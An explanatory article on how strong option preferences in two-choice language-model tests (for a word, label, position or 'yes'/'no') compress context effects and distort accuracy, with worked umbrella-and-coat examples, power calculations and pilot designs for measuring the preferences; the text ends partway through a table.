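# Strong option preferences in two-choice tests of language models: how they hide context effects and how to design around them

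## Two-option tests and the preferences models bring to them

A two-option test gives a language model a prompt and exactly two permitted answers, and records which one the model returns. Evaluators like the format because it takes little compute and is easy to score. But models often favour one of the two answers even when the prompt gives them no reason to, and a strong enough preference can hide the effect the evaluator is looking for.

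Suppose a model reads a weather forecast and must then answer "umbrella" or "coat". Rain makes "umbrella" correct and frost makes "coat" correct. The model answers "umbrella" after 97 of 100 rain forecasts and 92 of 100 frost forecasts, so it gets 97 + 8 = 105 of 200 answers right, an accuracy of 52.5%. It answered "umbrella" slightly less often after frost, as it should, but someone who looks only at the accuracy will conclude that the forecast makes no difference. The small drop may be the only visible sign of a sizeable effect, or it may be noise, since 200 trials are too few to tell.

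### Where the format appears

Comparisons of models' values often use two-option tests. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models scenarios with two defensible courses of action and scored each model by the share of its answers that fell on one side. Because neither option is correct, accuracy can't reveal a position bias, and a preference for one slot can look like a value unless the options are swapped. A balanced result can also be ambiguous. When a Claude Opus model split almost evenly on matters of taste, such as a name for a café, *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) could not distinguish indifference from a habit of choosing the same position regardless of which option was there.

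Other evaluators ask a model which of two texts is better. A judge that always picks the first text scores 0.5 when every pair appears in both orders, as *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) notes, so a real preference between the texts can be hidden. *OSCAR* (2026) illustrates a related mistake, which is to leave position out of the analysis. In its example, the judge's true sensitivity to quality is always 1, but such an analysis estimates it at 0.08 once the position effect reaches 4.

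Tests of self-knowledge can also use the two-option format, for example by asking a model which of two answers it would give to some other prompt. Tests of whether an agent should act can use it as well. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models on a benchmark about when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini reached nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even where it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The two accuracies alone don't show that Gemma needs to call the tool more often and Phi less often.

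A misreading can also lead people to attribute a trait to a model that it doesn't have. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes a hypothetical questionnaire on violence in which "yes" more often indicates violence than peacefulness. A model with a higher built-in probability for "yes" would appear violent, and reversing the questions might reverse the finding. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, raises the same concern about safety checks, because an audit that asks each question in only one form can pass or fail a system for reasons unrelated to its values.

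*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) recounts that Zhao and colleagues described the problem in 2021 for few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few worked examples, and offered a correction called contextual calibration. Researchers were still training models to reduce it in 2026, when *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a reward for choosing the same content when the options change order.

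### From token scores to answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(u_w) / Σ exp(u_v)

Here u_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

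Only two tokens matter in a two-option test, at least when each answer is a single token. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum, and taking the natural logarithm leaves

ln [P(umbrella) / P(coat)] = u_umbrella − u_coat

The left-hand side is the log-odds of "umbrella" against "coat", which equals the gap between their two logits. Log-odds of 0 mean that the answers are equally likely. Each further unit, called a nat, multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so log-odds of 2 correspond to odds of roughly 7.4 to 1. The sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−L)), converts log-odds L back to the probability of "umbrella", counting only the two permitted answers. Its curve is nearly straight around L = 0 and flattens towards the ends (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, chapter on logistic regression). In the forecast example, 97% corresponds to log-odds of about 3.5, and 92% to about 2.5.

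The observed answers also depend on decoding, the rule that picks a token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. If every rain forecast gave log-odds of 3.5 and every frost forecast 2.5, greedy decoding would return "umbrella" 200 times out of 200. Accuracy would be 50%, and the answers would not show the forecast's effect. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and would give results close to the 97 and 92 above.

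A setting called temperature lies between the two. It divides all the logits by a number τ before softmax, which also divides the log-odds by τ. Lower temperatures therefore increase the favourite's lead. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word vocabulary, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.5 the forecast model's log-odds would double to 7 and 5, and "umbrella" would appear in 99.9% of answers after rain and 99.3% after frost.

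### Four kinds of preference

"Preference" here means that a model's probabilities tilt towards one answer, not that the model wants that answer. A preference can be for several features of an answer at once.

A model's preference may be for a particular word. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b pairs of documents that recommended rival terms, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and averaged the model's preference between the two words over four versions of each prompt. The versions swapped which document came first and which word the newer document recommended, so any preference left in the average was for the word itself. Fitch had picked the pairs by hand to keep these preferences small, but still needed a rule to flag any that exceeded 2 nats.

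A model's preference may attach to a label or to a position, and the two are easy to confuse. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked models to pick one of four identifiers, ZK, MP, RV and QT, which the prompt described as arbitrary. A version of Cohere's Command model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever RV stood in the list. Grok 3 chose the first option in all 50 of its answers, whichever identifier stood there. Choices were detectably uneven in many combinations of model version, task and label set: 199 of 363 with arbitrary identifiers, 245 of 309 with ordered labels such as A1, and 299 of 381 with familiar words. Position effects also varied in direction. Of 711 cases, 266 showed attraction to the first option and 211 showed avoidance of it. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* traces the bias in multiple-choice tests with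 the familiar letter labels mainly to the label tokens themselves.

A two-option test can't separate a preference for an option's content from a preference for its label or position unless the layout changes between trials. If the prompt always prints "(A) umbrella" above "(B) coat", a model that keeps returning "A" may favour the umbrella, the letter or the top line, and more trials in that layout won't show which.

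Studies disagree about whether models lean towards "yes" or "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a lean towards "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, also found a moderate lean towards "no" across twelve models on balanced question sets. Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on simple inferences and found leans both ways. The model that leaned most towards "yes", Qwen3 0.6B, scored 54.8% overall, but when the correct answer was "no", it scored only 16% on valid inferences and 3% on invalid ones. It is safest to expect that a given model will lean one way and to test which way it does.

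A yes/no answer also combines preferences for a word, a position and a verdict. Huang measured these separately in ten frontier models on moral dilemmas, using a scale where 1 is the strongest possible preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a preference of 0.70 for the word "no" and 0.21 for the option printed last, with no clear preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna, with its reasoning effort set to none, had almost no preference for either word, but when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", it still had a preference of 0.42 for the affirmative verdict, which endorses whatever the question proposed.

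### One stimulus or two alternatives

A model's tendency to answer "no" affects yes/no questions but not questions that offer two alternatives. It makes the model recommend an umbrella less often when asked "Should the traveller take an umbrella?" and a coat less often when asked "Should the traveller take a coat?" When the question is "Should the traveller take an umbrella or a coat?", "no" isn't one of the options, but a preference for a particular word, label or position can still affect the answer.

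*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compared plain yes/no questions with choices between two written-out propositions, using the same stories. On the yes/no questions, the models leaned towards "no" in every combination of model and language, by 0.11 on average. When choosing between propositions, they leaned on average towards the one listed second, by 0.05, and towards the one containing the term named in the question, by 0.08. (Each figure is half the difference between two shares of answers.) These average biases are modest, but they differ between the formats, so a correction for one format would not fix the other.

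### Two senses of "base rate"

"Base rate" can mean how often the model picks an option or how often that option is correct. In the forecast example, the model picks "umbrella" 94.5% of the time, and "umbrella" is correct 50% of the time. Accuracy depends on both rates. If 80% of the forecasts were for rain, the same model would score about 79% and look competent.

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, examined how often models choose each letter and how often each letter is correct on MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 four-choice questions. To measure the models' preferences, they removed the question, replaced every option with the word "choice", and averaged the probability of each letter over all 24 orders. Every model they tested favoured A. The correct answers were also slightly uneven, with A correct for 23.1% of questions and D for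 27.0%, averaged over subjects. GPT-2, an early and weak model, answered A almost regardless of the question, and its accuracy was 23.1%. When the researchers rearranged the options so that A was never correct, its accuracy fell to 0.7%. When they excluded a different letter instead, its accuracy rose to about 33%.

A model's preference for one option can hide an ability or make the model appear to have one it lacks. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) observes that when a test uses a single option order, favouring the slot that holds the correct answer looks exactly like recognising the answer.

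A prompt may also state how often each answer is correct, and this stated base rate influences the model's existing preference between the answers. In *Represented but misread* (2026), the log-odds of models without post-training (the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) shifted too little in response. The log-odds of the post-trained versions of Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2 shifted more than the study's benchmark.

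### The additive model

Two quantities are enough to describe the forecast example:

log-odds of "umbrella" after rain = b + δ/2

log-odds of "umbrella" after frost = b − δ/2

The average of the two lines is b, the option preference. Their difference is δ, the context effect. The counts in the example fit b = 3 and δ = 1, which give log-odds of 3.5 and 2.5. Changing the forecast from frost to rain multiplies the odds of "umbrella" by about 2.7, from 12:1 to 33:1, but "umbrella" is much more likely in both cases. Halving δ is only a convention. Fitch also uses it and reports half-effects, so an effect of 0.5 in that study corresponds to δ = 1.

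Logistic regression has this form, with a constant bias term added to the weighted evidence, and recent work on position bias uses it too. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) writes an option's logit as a content term plus a position term. *DIAL* (2026) gives each model that judges texts its own order term in the log-odds. On this view, b in a fixed layout is a sum that includes the model's preferences for the word, the label and the position.

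For a single pair of contexts, the two equations are true by definition, because they only restate two measured log-odds as an average and a difference. Expecting δ to stay the same when b changes, say after the options swap places, is an assumption. AnyJev describes its additive model as an approximation, and the terms may not be fixed traits of a language model. Fitch found that Gemma's lean towards the first document ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 nats across ten ways of presenting the same disagreement. The value of b likewise depends on both the model and the prompt, and it need not equal the log-odds that the model would show with no forecast.

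## Why accuracy stays near chance when the context has an effect

When a test contains equal numbers of rain and frost forecasts, its accuracy depends only on how far apart the two rates of "umbrella" are. After rain, the share of correct answers is the rate of "umbrella", p_rain. After frost it is 1 − p_frost, because every answer other than "umbrella" is "coat". Averaging the two gives

accuracy = p_rain/2 + (1 − p_frost)/2 = 1/2 + (p_rain − p_frost)/2

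A model that answers "umbrella" equally often after both forecasts scores 50%, whether that rate is 50% or 100%. Each percentage point by which the rate after rain forecasts exceeds the rate after frost forecasts adds half a point to accuracy. A strong preference therefore limits the score. If a model answers "umbrella" after 97% of frost forecasts, it can't score above 51.5%, even if it answers correctly after every rain forecast. This limit follows from how accuracy is calculated, so it holds whether or not the additive model does.

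### Compression

The additive model predicts that the same context effect moves the two rates less when the option preference is strong. With a context effect of δ = 1 and no option preference (b = 0), the log-odds of "umbrella" are 0.5 after rain and −0.5 after frost, so the rates are 62.2% and 37.8% and accuracy is 62.2%. With the same context effect and b = 4, the log-odds are 4.5 and 3.5, the rates are 98.9% and 97.1%, and accuracy is 50.9%. In both cases, changing the context from frost to rain multiplies the odds of "umbrella" by 2.72.

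The difference comes from the shape of the sigmoid curve. Its slope is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "umbrella", so a small shift δ in log-odds changes the probability by about δ × p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at p = 50% and about 0.020 at p = 98%. When b = 4, frost raises the odds of "coat" from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 33. The odds nearly triple, but "coat" is so rare that its probability rises by less than two percentage points. This shrinking of a fixed log-odds effect near 0% and 100% is called compression.

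| b | Slope p(1 − p) at b | "Umbrella" after rain | "Umbrella" after frost | Accuracy | Trials per forecast for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 62.2% | 60 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 59.8% | 80 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 92.4% | 81.8% | 55.3% | 150 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 97.1% | 92.4% | 52.3% | 360 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 98.9% | 97.1% | 50.9% | 920 |

All rows have δ = 1. A preference of 1 nat lowers accuracy by only 2.5 points, so weak preferences are mostly a minor problem. Beyond about 2 nats, each additional nat shrinks the margin above 50% by a factor of two to three. With b = 4, the context effect would have to be about 5.8 nats, nearly six times its value in the table, to bring accuracy back to 62.2%.

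Preferences of that size occur. The version of Cohere's Command that nearly always chose the identifier RV favoured it by 47 to 1 over the other three identifiers combined, which is a log-odds of about 3.9.

### The greedy-decoding threshold

With greedy decoding, accuracy drops abruptly rather than gradually as |b| grows. The model answers "umbrella" whenever the log-odds are above 0 and "coat" whenever they are below, so it gets both forecasts right only if b + δ/2 > 0 after rain and b − δ/2 < 0 after frost. When δ is positive, both conditions hold only when |b| < δ/2, and accuracy is then 100%. When |b| > δ/2, the two log-odds have the same sign, so the model gives the same answer to both forecasts and accuracy is exactly 50%. With δ = 1, accuracy is 100% at b = 0 and 50% at b = 4.

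Sampling at a lower temperature moves results towards these extremes because it increases b and δ by the same factor. At a temperature of 0.5, accuracy rises from 62.2% to 73.1% when b = 0 and falls from 50.9% to 50.04% when b = 4. When b is large, an evaluator who lowers the temperature to reduce noise may therefore hide what little of the effect was still visible.

A real test has many items, each with its own b, so greedy accuracy is 50% plus half the share of items whose preference is weaker than δ/2. A score of 55% could mean that the forecast flipped the answer on one item in ten, while the model gave the same answer both times on the other nine. The score depends on how many items were close enough to balance to flip, so it shows little about how strongly the forecast moved the rest.

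Reading probabilities from the model doesn't avoid the threshold if the analysis then keeps only the highest-scoring answer. Bhatt and Ivanova, for instance, extract log-probabilities for each permitted answer, correct them for bias, and record the answer with the highest corrected value as the model's response, which is a greedy rule. Without such a correction, the rule would discard any context effect too small to change which answer scores highest.

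The order effects Fitch measured, which correspond to δ/2, were all below 0.9 nats. A word preference of 1 nat would by itself hide every one of them from greedy decoding. Fitch recorded log-probabilities instead of answers and detected the order effect in all ten conditions.

### The cost in trials

Sampled answers still carry information when b is large, but a test needs many more of them. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two rates (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The usual approximation for the number of trials per forecast is

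n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_rain(1 − p_rain) + p_frost(1 − p_frost)] / (p_rain − p_frost)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. With δ = 1, the formula gives about 60 trials per forecast at b = 0 and about 920 at b = 4. The opening example, with b = 3, needed about 360 trials per forecast but had 100.

Between b = 0 and b = 4, the gap between the rates shrinks about 13-fold, which by itself would multiply the required trials by nearly 180. But answers also become less variable as the rates approach 100%, which shrinks the bracketed term about 12-fold, so the required trials increase only 15-fold. For modest effects, n is close to 15.7 / [δ² p(1 − p)], so halving the slope, p(1 − p), doubles the trials and halving δ quadruples them.

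These figures apply when the analysis compares the two rates. Many evaluators instead test whether overall accuracy differs from 50%, treating each answer as a coin flip. That makes almost no difference at b = 0, but at b = 4 it raises the total number of trials needed from about 1,840 to about 14,400. The coin-flip test allows for far more random variation than exists, since a model that nearly always answers "umbrella" gets almost exactly half the trials right every time.

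In a small test at b = 4, with 60 trials per forecast, the model would answer "coat" only two or three times in total, which is too few for any analysis to show much about the context's effect.

The trials must also be independent. Repeating a prompt under greedy decoding should return the same answer each time, so the repeats add no information. Sampling 920 answers to a single pair of prompts estimates δ for that pair, but it can't show that the forecast affects answers for other wordings or items.

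### Pooling items with different preferences

Averaging across items can hide strong preferences. Suppose half the items have b = 4 and half have b = −4, perhaps because the favoured word differs between them, and δ = 1 for all. The model then has a strong preference and an appreciable context effect on every item, but across the whole test it answers "umbrella" 50.9% of the time after rain and 49.1% after frost. The overall rate is 50%, so the model seems to have no preference, and accuracy is 50.9%, so the forecast seems to have almost no effect.

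The same cancellation occurs when researchers average over models. *PowerBench* (2026), which measures bias in how models handle requests that would shift power, reports both signed and unsigned bias because opposite biases in different models cancel in the signed mean. An unsigned measure needs its own baseline, since noise alone makes it positive. For differences in refusal between eight languages, *PowerBench* estimates that baseline by shuffling the links between verdicts and languages 2,000 times and measuring the range that remains. A test with crossed items could similarly use the average absolute value of b, which would also need a baseline for noise.

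Converting pooled rates back to log-odds doesn't recover the effect. The 50.9% and 49.1% in the example above correspond to log-odds of about 0.037 and −0.037, a difference of 0.07, although the difference for every item is 1. With opposite preferences of 1, 2 or 3 nats, the pooled difference would be 0.79, 0.43 or 0.19. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) works through an equivalent of the 1-nat case, with two groups of patients instead of two kinds of item, and also gets 0.79.

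Statisticians call this property of log-odds noncollapsibility. It arises because we average probabilities, and the curve has already compressed the extreme items. Unequal preferences are enough to cause it, even if they aren't opposite. If half the items have b = 0 and half have b = 4, the pooled log-odds differ by 0.70. A toy table in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) shows that a whole population's odds ratio can even fall outside the range of its two subgroups' odds ratios.

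In medicine the distortion is often minor. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Campbell and Jansen (2026) use an invented trial population, half smokers and half non-smokers, whose baseline log-odds of lung disease are 0 and −2 respectively. A treatment that changes the log-odds by −0.5 in each group changes them by −0.425 in the combined population, which is 15% less. They expect the bias to be small compared with sampling error in most applications, and suggest checking for it when baselines span more than one or two units of log-odds. Unselected items in a language-model test could easily span more. Even Fitch's limit of 2 nats in either direction allows a spread of 4.

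*Rothman diagrams* (2023) notes that noncollapsibility pulls an estimate towards zero but never past it. In its example, two age groups share an odds ratio of 1.537, but a population with roughly equal numbers of each has an odds ratio of 1.229, which is about half the effect in log-odds. So if every item has the same δ and appears equally often in both contexts, pooling can't create an effect or reverse one. Collecting more trials won't correct the estimate, because the shrinkage comes from the mixture of items, not from noise.

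To fix this, an evaluator who can read token probabilities should compute the log-odds difference for each item and then average the differences, which gives exactly 1 in all these examples. An evaluator who has only sampled answers can estimate a separate preference for each item. Accuracy doesn't need this treatment, because pooled accuracy is the average of the items' accuracies. For the half-and-half mixture of b = 0 and b = 4, it is 56.6%, midway between 62.2% at b = 0 and 50.9% at b = 4.

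### Comparing models or conditions

Researchers often test whether one model uses the context more than another, or whether changing the prompt makes a model use it more. Both are questions about a statistical interaction, where the size of one factor's effect depends on another factor. Comparing accuracies can lead to the wrong answer in several ways.

Differences in option preference (b) can make two models score differently even when the forecast shifts their log-odds by the same amount (δ). With δ = 1, a model with b = 0 scores 62.2% and one with b = 4 scores 50.9%. Differences in preference can also hide a difference in context effect. A model with b = 2 and δ = 1 scores 55.3%, and so does a model with b = 0 and δ = 0.43. The model with the larger context effect can even score lower. A model with b = 3 and δ = 2 scores 55.1%, while a model with no preference and half the context effect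 scores 62.2%.

Differences in b between conditions are easy to produce by accident. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* reports that translating its 18 dilemmas into English flipped between two and six of the choices, depending on the model. In Braun's tests, where rewording the question produced the lean towards "no", the effect on accuracy depended heavily on which errors were most common beforehand, as the additive model would predict. With δ unchanged, a push towards "no" raises accuracy in a model that began by favouring "yes", because b moves closer to zero, and lowers it in a model that already favoured "no", because b moves further from zero.

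Psychologists have met the same problem in memory research. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) considered an imaginary experiment with two study conditions, in which people tried to recall material after 5 or 20 seconds. Recall fell further in one condition than in the other, but this did not establish that people forgot faster in that condition. Loftus drew four possible curves linking the quality of the stored information to the probability of recall, all of which rose steadily and fitted the data. Under two of them, forgetting was faster in that condition, under another it was equally fast in both, and under the last it was slower.

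In a two-by-two design, the only interaction that remains under every such change of scale is a crossover, where the direction of an effect differs between conditions. If rain makes one model choose "umbrella" more often and another choose it less often, no rising curve can remove the disagreement, but if rain raises the rate in both models by different amounts, some rising curve will make the amounts equal. Loftus's argument doesn't apply to main effects, so accuracy above 50% still shows, subject to sampling error, that the forecast moved the answers in the right direction.

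Larger designs can reveal a little more, because when both factors have at least three levels, some patterns of rates are impossible under any additive model on any scale. In Loftus's illustration, raising one cell from 0.40 to 0.55 produced an interaction that no rescaling could remove. *The monotonic linear model* (2026) discusses how to test whether an interaction can be removed by rescaling.

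Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, found that the warning was still little known after 33 years. None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they checked mentioned it, and only 4 of 100 students and academics recognised a removable interaction. Of 66 significant interactions published in a journal on ageing in 2008, 4 were clear or probable crossovers.

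They also warn about comparing a model whose rate changes with the forecast to a saturated model that answers "umbrella" every time. If the forecast truly had zero effect on the second model, the difference between the models would survive any rescaling, because rescaling can't turn a zero effect into a non-zero one. But a rate stuck at 100% leaves almost no power to detect a change, so the apparent zero may be a small effect that the trials missed.

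In research on reasoning, for example, people have judged whether arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions were logically valid. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reports figures from a 1983 experiment in which people accepted 92% of both valid and invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones. For decades, most researchers took this to mean that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions. Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that believability might only make people more willing to answer "valid", without changing their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

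The 1983 rates still show an interaction when converted to log-odds. The difference is 0 for believable conclusions, where both rates are close to the ceiling, and about 2.3 for unbelievable ones. Better evidence comes from Trippas and colleagues, who used confidence ratings to reanalyse 22 studies with 993 participants. They found no general effect of believability on the ability to separate valid from invalid arguments, although the effect varied with people's reasoning ability. They had to model differences between people and between arguments because pooling the data could have distorted the result.

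### Choosing between probabilities and log-odds

The right scale depends on the question. Rohrer and Arslan simulate a mentoring programme meant to stop employees from leaving in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*. The programme cuts the share who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The reduction is about four times as large for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but more than twice as large for remote workers in log-odds (1.46 against 0.59). A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible this year should mentor the on-site workers. If the high on-site quitting rate is temporary, the log-odds are a better guide to where the programme works best.

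Probabilities are the better measure when the question is what users will experience. A model with b = 4 tells 97 out of 100 travellers facing frost to take an umbrella. The one-nat shift in its log-odds doesn't help those travellers, and its accuracy of 50.9% fairly describes how useful it is. Probabilities can also be pooled without distortion, and they stay finite when a model gives the same answer every time, whereas the observed log-odds become infinite. Log-odds can also make a trivial difference look large. A change from 99.9% to 99.99% is 2.3 nats, but it affects fewer than one answer in a thousand.

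Log-odds are better suited to testing whether the model responds to the context at all, and to estimating how that response would appear if the preference were weaker. The same shift in log-odds is possible from any starting rate, whereas the same shift in percentage points would push high starting rates past 100%. Campbell and Jansen cite a similar argument from medicine, that one odds ratio can hold across populations with very different baseline risks. Log-odds also suit language models because softmax exactly determines the curve relating them to token probabilities. Loftus accepted that researchers who know the curve can convert their data and analyse the underlying quantity directly.

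Softmax describes only the last step of the computation, and a constant δ remains an assumption. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that, in studies of people, a log-odds transformation may tidy the data without being the scale on which the underlying process works. If two models differ in δ, we can safely say that the forecast moves their log-odds by different amounts, but we would need other evidence to say that one model "understands" forecasts better.

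An evaluator can often avoid depending on the choice of scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend matching, which means adjusting the test so that the groups start from the same level before comparing the effects. Two language models can be matched by comparing them on items where their preferences are about equal, ideally close to zero. If both have b = 0, the model with the larger δ also has the higher accuracy, so the two scales rank them the same way. Where matching isn't possible, Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison under several plausible transformations, including log-odds and d′ (a measure of how well the answers separate two kinds of trial). A difference that keeps its direction under all of them is much less likely to come from the preference alone.

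## Measuring the model's preference before testing the context

An evaluator should estimate the model's option preference first, because it determines how many trials the test needs and which items allow a fair comparison between two models. The evaluator can estimate it with a pilot that uses the same model, settings, question wording and option pairs as the main test, but leaves out the contexts that favour one answer.

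### The pilot procedure

For each pair of options, the evaluator should:

1. Ask the question with no context.
2. Ask it again after each of several sentences meant to favour neither option, such as "The bulletin lasts three minutes."
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with the options in the opposite order.
4. If the prompt labels the options, repeat everything with the labels swapped, and then with another set of labels, such as 1 and 2 instead of A and B.
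5. Send some of the prompts again unchanged, to see how much the answers vary on their own.

With five neutral sentences and two label sets, this comes to 48 prompts per pair, plus the repeats. An evaluator who can read token probabilities needs to run each prompt only once. Sampled answers give a much less precise estimate. If the log-odds of "umbrella" are 3, 100 answers estimate them only to within about 0.9 either way. If all 100 answers are "umbrella", the pilot shows only that the log-odds are probably above 3.5.

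Repeating the original prompt unchanged shows how much the model's answers vary without relabelling, so that this variation isn't mistaken for a label effect. When Satla and Nagaraj relabelled the options of 50 reasoning questions, GPT-4o changed 11 answers, but it also changed 4 when they repeated the original prompt. Its score stayed at 39 out of 50 after the relabelling because five new errors offset five corrections.

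Steps 1 and 2 measure different baselines, and *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) uses both. It tests models' choices with a scenario alone, with a neutral user message added, and with a biased message added instead. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of adding a message, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the biased content.

### Separating word, label and position

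Suppose the pilot gives these log-odds for the umbrella, whichever letter stands for it:

| Layout, top line first | Log-odds of umbrella |
|---|---|
| (A) umbrella, (B) coat | 3.0 |
| (A) coat, (B) umbrella | 0.8 |
| (B) umbrella, (A) coat | 2.2 |
| (B) coat, (A) umbrella | 1.6 |

The average log-odds, 1.9, is the model's preference for the umbrella itself. The log-odds average 2.6 when the umbrella is on the top line and 1.2 when it is on the bottom line, and half of that gap, 0.7, is the preference for the top line. The log-odds average 2.3 when the umbrella is A and 1.5 when it is B, so the preference for the letter A is half of that gap, 0.4. In the first layout, the umbrella is on the top line and labelled A, so all three preferences favour it and add up to 3.0.

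An evaluator who ran only the first two layouts would correctly find a preference of 1.9 for the umbrella. But A is on the top line in both, so the remaining 1.1 could come from the letter, the position or both. The four layouts also let the evaluator check whether the three preferences simply add. If they do, the two layouts with A on top should have the same average as the two with B on top, and here both average 1.9. A difference would mean that something else matters, such as whether the letters are in alphabetical order.

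The evaluator needs to test more than one pair of labels, because Huang found that the same model could favour the first option under one pair and the last option under another. The evaluator can also assign labels at random, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does while also controlling for option order and prompt wording. Random assignment stops a label preference from favouring either option on average, but the evaluator must record each assignment to measure that preference.

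If only the chosen answers are available, two numbers describe the order effect better than one. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) separates how often the chosen option changes with the order from how unevenly the answers to those items are split between the letters. Suppose a model answers "A" 58% of the time when each item appears in both orders. The order could be changing the choice on 20% of items, with "A" making up 90% of the answers to those items, or on 80% of items, with "A" making up only 60%. Both cases produce the same overall share, but the order affects four times as many items in the second.

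### Why one neutral prompt is not enough

The topic and length of any sentence, and its relation to the question, can each change the model's answer. Researchers ran into this problem with contextual calibration, which estimates a model's preference by replacing the real input with a supposedly content-free one such as "N/A". *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) reported that the choice of replacement affected accuracy, although many choices worked well.

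Later work found cases where these corrections fail. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that correcting the early model GPT-J with a single token such as "N/A" left it leaning slightly towards the positive class, while correcting it with the same number of random English words did not. Random text worked better when it was about as long as the real inputs. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task on which both kinds of correction failed. The model had to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and with "N/A" in place of both texts, it leaned towards saying that it did, perhaps because the two texts matched.

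These were older models, but ordinary sentences can cause the same problem. For example, "The forecast covers the northern counties" may suggest cold weather and favour the coat, even if it is meant to be neutral. Suppose five neutral sentences give log-odds of 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 for "umbrella", while rain gives 3.5 and frost 2.5. Compared with only the fifth sentence (3.4), rain adds 0.1 and frost subtracts 0.9, as if the model used only the frost forecasts. Compared with the average of all five (3.0), rain adds 0.5 and frost subtracts 0.5. A poor baseline can therefore distort claims about which forecast caused the context effect, but it doesn't change the effect itself, because the difference between rain and frost is 1.0 with either baseline.

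The wording of the question also matters. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose one item from each of 200 pairs, in both orders, using 50 paraphrases of the same question. Small changes in wording shifted the choices, often for no reason the researchers could identify. Preferences also depended on the type of option. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first option 82% of the time when the options were people's names and 63% when they were numbers. A pilot with different words or a different question may therefore be a poor guide to the main test.

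### Reversed wording for yes/no questions

If a model answers "no" to "Should the traveller take an umbrella?", the answer may mean that the umbrella is unnecessary, or it may only reflect a bias towards the word "no". To tell these apart, the evaluator can also ask the reversed question, "Should the traveller leave the umbrella at home?", where "no" recommends taking the umbrella.

Suppose the model answers "yes" to the first question 30% of the time and "no" to the second 80% of the time. Both answers recommend taking the umbrella, so the average, 55%, is an estimate of the model's judgment. Half the difference, 25 percentage points, measures its lean towards "no". With only the first question, the model would have seemed to be against taking the umbrella. Dong and colleagues used reversed wordings in the same way, to distinguish a preference for "no" from reluctance to act.

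The reversed question should use an opposite term rather than add a negation. "Shouldn't the traveller take an umbrella?" is a poor choice because people and models differ in what they mean by "yes" to it. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, a standard reading of the opening "yes" or "no" contradicted the rest of the model's sentence in 31.3% of replies to negative questions and 3.3% of replies to plain ones.

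Opposite terms can be imperfect too, since a model might reject both "wise" and "a mistake" as descriptions of the same action. Using several pairs of wordings helps, and Huang used twelve for each dilemma. Reversing the wording also can't reveal a preference for the affirmative verdict, like the one Huang found in GPT-5.6-Luna. Detecting that preference requires replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels.

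#### Three answer habits

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* shows why swapping the option order isn't enough. It collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages, about as many as 105 moral stories. The three habits vary widely between models, and each needs a different remedy. (Sizes are again half the difference between two shares.)

| Habit | Average | Range across models | What cancels it |
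|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "no" | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.19 | Reversed wording |
| Choosing the second proposition | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.12 | Swapped order |
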